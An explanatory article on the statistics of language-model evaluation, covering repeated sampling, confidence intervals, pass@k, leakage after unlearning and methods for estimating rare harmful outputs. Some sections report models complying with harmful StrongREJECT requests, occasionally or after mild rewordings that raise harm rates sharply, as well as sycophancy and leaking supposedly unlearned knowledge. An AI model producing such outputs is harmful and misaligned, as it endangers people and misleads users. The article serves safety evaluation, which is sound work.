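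Repeated answers to the same question can be consistent in some respects and vary in others. On a question about principal component analysis, a method for condensing many variables into a few, GPT models recognised the need to put the variables on a common scale in 99% of runs, supplied a supporting chart in 53%, and justified the number of components they kept in 16%. An evaluator who read one run would almost certainly reach the right conclusion about scaling but would learn very little about how often the models include a chart.

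Ni and colleagues don't explain why they chose 100 runs. Far fewer can show that results vary, since a model that succeeds half the time will produce both a success and a failure within five runs 94% of the time. Estimating the success rate takes more runs, and even 50 successes in 100 leave a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. As with refusals, repeating the prompt doesn't correct errors in the marking. In one question about a histogram, none of the 100 charts met the criterion for axes because none matched the reference image. This shows that the mismatch is consistent, but not whether the charts were bad or the criterion was too strict. The runs date from March to June 2025, so the models were old by the time of publication, and Ni and colleagues don't claim that newer ones are equally unstable.

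### Knowledge that a model was supposed to lose

For some evaluators, even one bad completion matters. Developers use machine unlearning to remove specific information from a trained model, such as personal data or the text of a copyrighted book, while keeping its other abilities. They have usually tested the result with one greedy answer per question. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed drawing many completions instead and calculating an upper bound on how often the model leaks the information. When they examined single questions most closely, they drew 1,024 completions.

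One test used a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. A completion counted as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. Greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The observed rates were lower than the bounds, so fewer than 38% of questions may have leaked in more than one completion out of ten. But if every question had the same number of sampled completions, each question in that 38% must have leaked at least once, because questions with no leaks would all share the lowest bound, which was 10% or less. This is evidence of leakage, but it falls well short of the paper's claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned information.

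When leakage is a matter of degree, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that a completion leaks more than a fraction $x$ of the information:

$$\Pr(X > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of the $n$ sampled completions that leak no more than $x$, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,024 draws and $\alpha = 0.05$, the last term is 3.8 percentage points. Even if no completion leaks anything, the bound is still 3.8%, because it has to hold for every value of $x$ at once. An evaluator who fixes a single threshold in advance can use the binomial bound, which is 0.3% after 1,024 draws without a leak.

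For two unlearning methods tested on questions about invented authors, average leakage under sampling matched the greedy score, but individual completions varied considerably around that average. For harmful requests, however, the three models that Scholten and colleagues examined gave more toxic responses on average under sampling than under greedy decoding.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when a user keeps trying. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ completions. If the grader marks each completion simply as a leak or not, this equals the probability of at least one leak in $k$ draws. They drew $n = 200$ completions per question and, for a question with $c$ leaks, estimated that probability as

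$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ completions that contain a leak.

On the same set of questions about invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a small Llama model after unlearning with a common method called NPO. At temperature 1 without truncation, the estimated chance of at least one leak rose from 20.6% in one draw to 74.5% in 128. The score of a model retrained without the information also rose, from 16.9% to 62.2%. Since that model had nothing to leak, its score must come from lucky guesses, questions that hint at their answers, and grader errors, and much of the NPO model's score presumably does too. In a test based on news articles, for example, a retrained model was asked which number would replace bus route 666 and gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

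The retrained model is therefore the right baseline, and NPO exceeded its score by about 4 percentage points with one draw and about 12 points with 128 draws. Reisizadeh and colleagues' new method scored only 4.1% with 128 draws. This is far below the retrained model's score, so the method seems to suppress even the correct guesses that a model without the knowledge would make.

### Why the recommended numbers differ

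| Source | Draws per prompt | What they estimate | Precision for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 1 to 10 | The most common label | Three draws find a label with a 90% rate 97% of the time, and one with a 60% rate 65% of the time |
| Broadwater | 20 to 50 | The failure rate | An observed rate of 10% has an interval of 1–32% with 20 draws and 3–22% with 50 |
| Ni and colleagues | 100 | The variation in scores | An observed success rate of 50% has an interval of 40–60% |
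| Reisizadeh and colleagues | 200 | The chance of a leak in up to 128 attempts | One leak in 200 gives an estimate of 64% for 128 attempts, and no leaks give zero |
| Scholten and colleagues | 1,024 | An upper bound on the leak rate | No leaks put the rate below 0.3% |

The number of draws needed to find the most common label depends on how much more common it is than the others. If one of two labels appears in 70% of outputs, an evaluator needs about 15 draws for a 95% chance that it is also the majority in the sample. At 60%, the evaluator needs about 65. Three draws are enough for requests that a model nearly always refuses, but ten are too few for borderline requests, and an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which requests are borderline.

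Rare outputs need even larger samples, such as the 3,000 draws for the harmful text in the earlier example. For this reason, researchers drew as many as 10,000 completions in a study of harmful outputs, described in a later section.

When the failure rate is low, a grader's false flags can outnumber the real failures, as the earlier harm-rate example showed, but they rarely change a majority label. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions at random, the majority label of ten harmless completions will almost never change, but the chance of at least one false leak in 128 draws is 72%. Someone searching for rare outputs therefore has to check each flagged completion, which is usually feasible because there are few of them (about two in every 200 harmless ones with this grader). Leaks that the grader misses are harder to find because they are mixed in with all the unflagged completions.

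## Should an evaluator add prompts or repeat the same ones?

An evaluator who can make 1,000 calls to a model could send 1,000 different prompts once each, or 100 prompts ten times each. Either way, the evaluator grades 1,000 completions and averages the scores. If the evaluator started again with a new set of prompts, the average would vary for two reasons. Some prompts are harder than others, and the model may succeed on a prompt in one run and fail on it in the next.

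Suppose the model succeeds on prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $t^2$ be the variance of these rates from prompt to prompt, and let $s^2$ be the average variance between runs of the same prompt, which is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. If each prompt gets $K$ runs, its observed rate has variance $t^2 + s^2/K$. Averaging over $n$ prompts, drawn independently from a large population, divides this by $n$:

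$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{t^2}{n} + \frac{s^2}{nK}$$

More prompts shrink both terms, but more repeats shrink only the second.

The table uses $t^2 = 0.15$ and $s^2 = 0.10$, which would hold if the model succeeded 89% of the time on half of the prompts and 11% on the other half. It gives standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, in percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score.

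| Design | Calls | Error for the average over all such prompts | Error for the average over the chosen prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 prompts, once each | 100 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 prompts, 100 times each | 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 times | 1,000 | 39 | 1.0 |

For measuring how the model does on prompts of this kind, 1,000 new prompts are far better than 100 repeated ones. Repeating the same 100 prompts can never bring the standard error below $\sqrt{0.15/100}$, or 3.9 points.

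The last column applies when the evaluator cares only about the chosen prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives as examples a famous unsolved problem and a driving test with published questions. In such cases the term $t^2/n$ drops out, and only the total number of calls matters.

Repeating the same prompt is better than adding others when the question is about that prompt alone, such as whether a model refuses a particular dangerous request. A thousand calls to the prompt measure the refusal rate to within about a percentage point, while a thousand different prompts would include that one at most once. Repetition can also expose faulty questions. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran a set of school mathematics problems 50 times each and picked out 18 on which a model kept giving the same answer and the grader kept marking it wrong. On inspection,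 44% of these were mislabelled or ambiguous.

### How much repetition has bought in practice

Zhang and colleagues describe benchmarking with a hierarchical model. Each prompt's success rate is drawn from an unknown distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $t^2$, and each run of the prompt succeeds with that probability. Because every result is 0 or 1, $t^2$ and the average variance between runs of the same prompt, $s^2$, must add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$. If a model always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the rest, $t^2$ is large and $s^2$ is zero, so repeating the same prompts adds no information.

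Repetition can reduce the variance by at most a factor of $1 + s^2/t^2$. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this ceiling by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt wordings. The median ceiling was 1.34, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. It would narrow the interval by 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

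These runs mostly used a temperature of 0.3, and repeated runs can narrow the interval more on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and their reported standard errors imply that 50 runs narrowed the interval by between 8% (Llama 3.1 70B on the MMLU-Pro benchmark) and about half (Ministral 8B on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark). They also report a gap of 18.6 points between the best and worst runs of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 mathematics problems. Independent draws would produce a gap of about 3 points, so something besides sampling probably contributed.

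New prompts may also cost much more than new runs. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check and a run costs $c_g$, a budget pays for $n = B/(c_p + Kc_g)$ prompts. Substituting this into the variance formula and minimising over $K$ gives

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{s^2\,c_p}{t^2\,c_g}}$$

With the variances that Zhou and colleagues measured, five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per prompt, mainly to estimate $s^2$, which one run per prompt can't separate from $t^2$. With two runs, the estimate of $s^2$ is half the share of prompts on which the results differ.

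Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repetition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers true-or-false questions on which a model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions, $t^2$, is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question, $s^2$, is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. That removes $s^2$ but raises $t^2$ to 1/4, the same total as before, so a single run is just as noisy and repetition no longer helps.

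### New prompts that are not really new

The formula assumes independent prompts, but benchmarks often include many variants of one template or many tasks from one source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from a benchmark that fills school mathematics templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

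A standard correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Sharing a source matters less when the tasks differ more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, 40 tasks from two code repositories were equivalent to about 26 tasks chosen at random.

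### Comparing two models

Repetition is more valuable when two models answer the same prompts, because hard prompts lower both scores and much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference. Suppose both models have the variances in the example and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The difference between their scores has a between-prompt variance of only 0.03 and a between-run variance of 0.20. With 100 prompts, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.8 points to 2.2. Sending 1,000 prompts once each would reduce it further, to 1.5 points.

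Wang measured these quantities for many pairs of models and found that run variation usually exceeded prompt variation in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one run, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual significance test. With pairing and averaging over many runs, 2 to 4 points are enough. This is compatible with the low ceiling Zhou and colleagues found, because their ceiling applies to a single model's score.

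### At least one success in k attempts

Evaluators of code and mathematics often also repeat prompts to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. For a prompt with success rate $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Making $k$ attempts and checking for a success gives only one yes-or-no result per prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead estimates pass@k from a larger number of attempts, $n$, of which $c$ succeed, using the formula that Reisizadeh and colleagues later applied to leaks.

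Any $k$ of the $n$ attempts are themselves $k$ independent draws, so they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected share of all-failing groups, among the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, even though the groups overlap. An all-failing group must come entirely from the $n-c$ failures, and there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] = 1-(1-p)^k$$

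and the expression in brackets is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an answer that is too low on average, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 78% and the shortcut gives 67%. With 40 successes in 200 the two nearly agree.

A model can have a high pass@k despite a low success rate. If it succeeds on 20% of its attempts at each problem, its pass@10 is 89%, but users benefit only if they can recognise the successful attempt. The averages also mix variation between problems with variation between attempts at the same problem. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%.

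Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k also ranks models unreliably. They ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions using up to 80 attempts per problem. On one competition, rankings by average accuracy settled after about 27 attempts, compared with 49 for pass@k. However, they judged both methods against the ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts. Pass@k measures something else, so some of its disagreement with that ranking may reflect this difference rather than noise.

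### The dispute over error bars

Miller recommends a 95% interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For results of 0 or 1 from one run per prompt, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of prompts. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that many specialised benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation.

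They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error computed from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs about the rate before seeing any data. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, $c$ successes in $n$ questions lead to a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\,1+n-c)$ distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The calculations below are for a benchmark of 20 questions.

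| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

The normal approximation is clearly wrong in the last two rows, but it is less bad at moderate sample sizes. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, which they count as part of "a fairly catastrophic failure". That seems too strong for a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5%. Their main simulations also favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they repeated the tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally performed at least as well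 as the normal ones.

The two sides agree about large benchmarks. Miller assumes many questions and suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for thousands. Their case against it is convincing for smaller sets with one run per prompt, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute. But the choice of formula often matters less than how the evaluator treats repeated runs. When Zhou and colleagues treated all 495 runs of a model as independent, the interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

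The Wilson formula doesn't fit repeated runs, because each prompt's score is then a fraction. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian model for questions that come in related groups. It gives each group its own success rate and also estimates how those rates are distributed. An evaluator could treat each prompt as a group of runs. Hariri and colleagues use a simpler Bayesian model, with a separate uniform prior for each prompt, that also handles graded results such as "partly correct". It ranks language models in the same order as average accuracy does, and it adds an interval. The interval describes the average over the benchmark's own prompts, so it leaves out the uncertainty about new prompts.

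### Reporting the runs

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a standard under which software engineering researchers report the average score, its standard deviation across runs, a confidence interval, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the model version, the settings and the date. Researchers keep adding runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, rather than fixing the number in advance. For a single prompt, a Wilson interval 10 percentage points wide requires about 35 runs if the model never fails and about 380 if it fails half the time.

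Ortin motivates the standard with a hypothetical model whose HumanEval score has a standard deviation of 34 points from run to run. The score can't vary that much if the answers to the 164 problems are independent, because the standard deviation of their average is then at most 3.9 points. In the actual test, at the high temperature of 2.0, the score's standard deviation was 1.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.0 for a small Qwen model.

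After 30 runs, Gemini's average score was 93.4%, with an interval of 92.9% to 93.8%. Ortin states that this interval covers repeated runs of the same 164 problems. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, Gemini's interval for the wider population would be roughly 90% to 97%, about eight times as wide. Gemini's 11-point lead over Qwen would still be about four standard errors without pairing the two models' scores on each problem.

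## How is the probability of a rare output estimated?

A model can refuse a harmful request repeatedly and still comply once in a few thousand tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by repeated sampling. They sent each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, 10,000 times to five small open models at temperature 1. They didn't use any of the usual tricks for getting past a refusal. A grader model scored every completion from 0 to 1, and completions that scored 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

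| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful completion in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

According to Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B give harmful answers to the same share of requests under greedy decoding. In small samples, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 draws per request it gives them to more, and the two models end up ten points apart.

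The last column counts requests that produced at least one harmful completion, so a request that produced one counts as much as a request that produced thousands. One harmful completion in 10,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A single false flag is also enough to count a safe request as harmful. But even if every flag on Olmo's completions was false, the false-flag rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. False flags therefore can't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless Llama's harmless answers are harder to grade.

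The experiment used about 16 million completions, yet a request that produced no harmful completions in it could still have a harm rate of 3 in 10,000. Estimating the probability of rarer outputs requires a method that uses less compute.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the change. In this case the other distribution, known as the proposal, comes from a modified copy of the model that is more prone to the behaviour. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives to text $y$, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability under the copy, and let $h(y)$ be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other. The harm rate is

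$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y) \;=\; \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over texts drawn from the copy, in which each harmful text counts with weight $p/q$. With $N$ draws from the copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

If the copy produces a text 2,000 times as often as the original, that text counts as 1/2,000 of a hit. The evaluator can calculate the weight for each text exactly, because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful text that the original can.

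Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who makes 500 plain draws sees nothing 95% of the time. If one harmful text does appear, the estimate is 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high. Now suppose the modified copy shows the behaviour in 20% of its completions. Five hundred draws from it contain about 100 harmful texts. In the best case the copy has raised the probability of every harmful text by the same factor, 2,000, so each hit has a weight of 0.0005 and the estimate is

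$$\frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = 0.0001$$

The number of hits varies by about 9 from one run to the next, so the typical error is 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million draws to be as accurate.

Real copies raise some harmful texts much more than others, and this makes the weights unequal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If $r$ is the copy's harm rate and $v$ is the variance of the hits' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

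$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{true rate}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{v}{r}\right)$$

The term with $1-r$ shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common in the copy. The term with $v$ is zero when all the weights are equal. In the example, if the weights have a standard deviation three times their mean, $v$ is 9 and the typical error rises from 9% to 31%. An evaluator who pushes the copy harder towards the behaviour gets more hits but may get a worse estimate, because the weights can become more unequal.

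Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 plain draws. They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

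The paper's main claim, that 500 samples can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, is plausible but hard to confirm with its data. At that rate, 10,000 plain draws contain one harmful text on average and none at all 37% of the time, so they are a noisier benchmark than a good estimate from the 500 samples would be. The paper also leaves out requests for which the plain draws contained no harmful text. The agreement between the two methods is more convincing for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, where the plain draws contain ten or more harmful texts on average.

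The method also needs access that many evaluators lack. Someone who receives only text from a company's servers can't make the modified copy or calculate the weights.

### When the copy misses part of the behaviour

Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 completions from the original model, one is bluntly harmful and nine open with a long warning before the harmful part, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The modified copy produces bluntly harmful texts 20% of the time, but produces harmful texts that open with a warning only once in 100,000 draws.

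In 500 draws from this copy, the evaluator will usually see about 100 blunt texts and no text with a warning. The estimate is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The weights of the 100 hits are nearly equal, so the estimate easily passes the usual check on their spread. About once in 200 runs, a text with a warning appears, and its weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. No individual run gives an estimate close to the true probability, although the average over all runs equals it exactly.

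Yang and colleagues describe this problem as under-coverage. The copy hardly ever produces the texts that would reveal it, so drawing a few hundred more completions from the same copy is unlikely to help. Comparing two copies made in different ways is a better check, although both may miss the same texts. The problem is worse for longer texts because a text's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the copy is 1% less likely than the original to choose each of 500 tokens, the text has a weight of about 150.

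Their own method builds the copy gradually. In each round, they draw texts from the current copy and adjust it to make the behaviour more frequent, with a penalty for concentrating on a few easily found texts. They strengthen or relax the penalty according to how unequal the weights have become. A signal separate from the definition of the event guides the adjustment. For an agent that gains special permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of any delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes draws on harmless cases, while one that is too narrow misses some harmful cases, which neither the penalty nor the weights can recover.

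Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular token. For events of that type with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to build the copy. With 128 draws per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

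An error of that size is tolerable when we would otherwise not know whether a rate is one in a million or one in a billion. But this method's 800-fold gain isn't directly comparable to the other method's gain of 10 to 20. Plain sampling becomes proportionally less efficient as events get rarer, so any method that works will have a larger advantage at one in 10 million than at one in 10,000. The events were also simpler than harmful advice, and nobody can check an estimate for harmful advice at one in a billion.

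### Weighted ensemble sampling

*Weighted ensemble sampling* avoids the modified copy. The technique comes from simulations of molecules, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text. All the tokens come from the original model, but the evaluator keeps stopping to decide which unfinished answers deserve more continuations. With 1,000 answers in progress, it works like this:

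1. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.001, so the weights add up to 1. The model continues every answer up to a checkpoint, for example the 20th token.
2. The evaluator sorts the unfinished answers into groups according to how likely they seem to end in the rare behaviour. Suppose 990 look ordinary and 10 look promising.
3. Each group gets 500 places. The evaluator fills them by picking members of the group at random, in proportion to their weights, and allows repeats. The ordinary group shrinks to 500, and the 10 promising answers become 500 copies.
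4. Each group keeps its total weight and divides it equally. An ordinary answer now has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198, and a promising one has 0.01/500, or 0.00002.
5. The model continues all 1,000 answers to the next checkpoint, with fresh random draws, so that copies of the same opening diverge. The evaluator repeats the sorting until the answers are complete, then adds up the weights of the harmful ones.

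If 5 of the 500 promising answers turn out to be harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a thousand plain draws would include a harmful answer only 9.5% of the time.

The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, because the random picking preserves each group's total weight, but badly chosen groups make the estimate noisier. A harmful text that continues an "ordinary" opening has a large weight, but with equal places for $M$ groups, no answer can weigh more than $M$ times what it would in plain sampling. Importance sampling has no such limit, which is how a single text in the earlier example could have a weight of 9. However, the 500 promising answers all come from ten openings, so they contain less information than 500 independent draws.

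Liu and colleagues first group the openings by the model's internal activations, because it is rarely possible to tell from a few words how an answer will continue. Later they group them by the grader's score for the unfinished text. Outsiders don't have access to the activations, but they can group by the score alone if they can have the model continue from a chosen opening.

The gains so far are modest. One test used a tiny story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 completions. With 14,336 stories per run, the best version was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the grader's score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping at random was 0.18 times as efficient. The paper doesn't report this ratio for the method of Angell and colleagues, but the spread it reports for that method implies about 0.6. But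 the best version gave an estimate of zero in only about 3% of runs, while plain sampling with the same number of stories would do so 84% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimates of their better versions were within 1% to 4% of the true rate, but the true rate isn't known that precisely. Their reference value comes from about a million plain draws, only 13 of which were toxic stories, so the true rate could be half that value or 70% higher.

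In a test of Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, with five runs per method and 1,024 draws per run, weighted ensemble estimates were closer to the reference than importance sampling estimates. But two of the three requests in the main comparison had harm rates between 2% and 4%, so harmful outputs were not really rare. With 1,024 draws, plain sampling would have varied between runs about as much as the weighted ensemble on one of these requests and less on the other. The weighted ensemble clearly improved on what plain sampling should achieve only for the third request, which had a harm rate of 0.25%.

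The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which made toxic stories more than six times as common, and reused the texts they already had. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low because the copy had mainly produced stories that met the stricter threshold. Most versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 2%. This matters in practice because safety teams revise their definitions of harm fairly often.

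### The same request in other words

Even an accurate rate for one prompt may be far from the rate for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimated the harm rate of each by importance sampling. The rates often differed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm rate of about 1 in 8 million. One rewording, which mostly replaced words with synonyms, raised the estimate to 28%.

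The lowest of these estimates are too small to check, and picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the contrast. Angell and colleagues avoided both problems in a follow-up with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 new completions for the original and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful completion rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some rewordings change the request slightly. One drops a question, and another replaces an admission of trickery with a request for help to "proceed legally". The test also used only the rewording with the highest estimate, so it doesn't measure how much a typical rewording changes the rate.

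Users phrase the same request in countless ways, which makes the distribution of rates across prompts more useful than any single rate. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose harm rate is at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ prompts, drawn independently from the same population, the chance that at least one has a harm rate above $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a harm rate above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the highest rates among the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. It also involved no real extrapolation, because when the formula uses only the observed rates, it gives a probability of zero for any rate above the highest one in the evaluation.

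### Forecasting from a few hundred prompts

A deployed model may receive millions of times as many prompts as an evaluator can test. One way to extrapolate is with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied it to the highest harm rates among a model's prompts.

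They convert each prompt's rate $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as the rate rises. For many kinds of distribution, the largest values follow a pattern known as the Gumbel tail. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the pattern is approximately a straight line for large $n$:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line to larger $n$. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the rate by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have rates above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have rates above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the next two exponents are about −2.7 and −1.8. The evaluator would then expect the worst of 10,000 prompts to have a harm rate of roughly 1 in 460, and the worst of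 100,000 a rate of roughly 1 in 60, although no prompt in the evaluation had a rate close to either.

To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used small subsets of the prompts to predict the highest rate in much larger subsets, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, which have had no safety training. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all the evaluation and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

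The average error across the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than one order of magnitude were off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Using only ten scores probably contributes to these large errors, because one unusual prompt among the ten can change the line's slope.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance, or of a key word within it, rather than the probability of harmful advice in general. This calculation takes a single run of the model, but it doesn't count the same information given in a different order. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 completions per prompt and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. There, the forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor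 of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which could estimate such rates with less computation.

Low rates also matter when there are many prompts. If users send 100,000 prompts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful completion, the chance of at least one harmful completion is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

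All these forecasts assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the evaluation. This assumption is least reliable for deliberate misuse, where errors matter most, because people trying to misuse a model change their prompts when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to millions or billions of prompts, but they had no data to test this. A later section describes forecasts that a developer checked against real traffic.

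### Rare prompts instead of rare outputs

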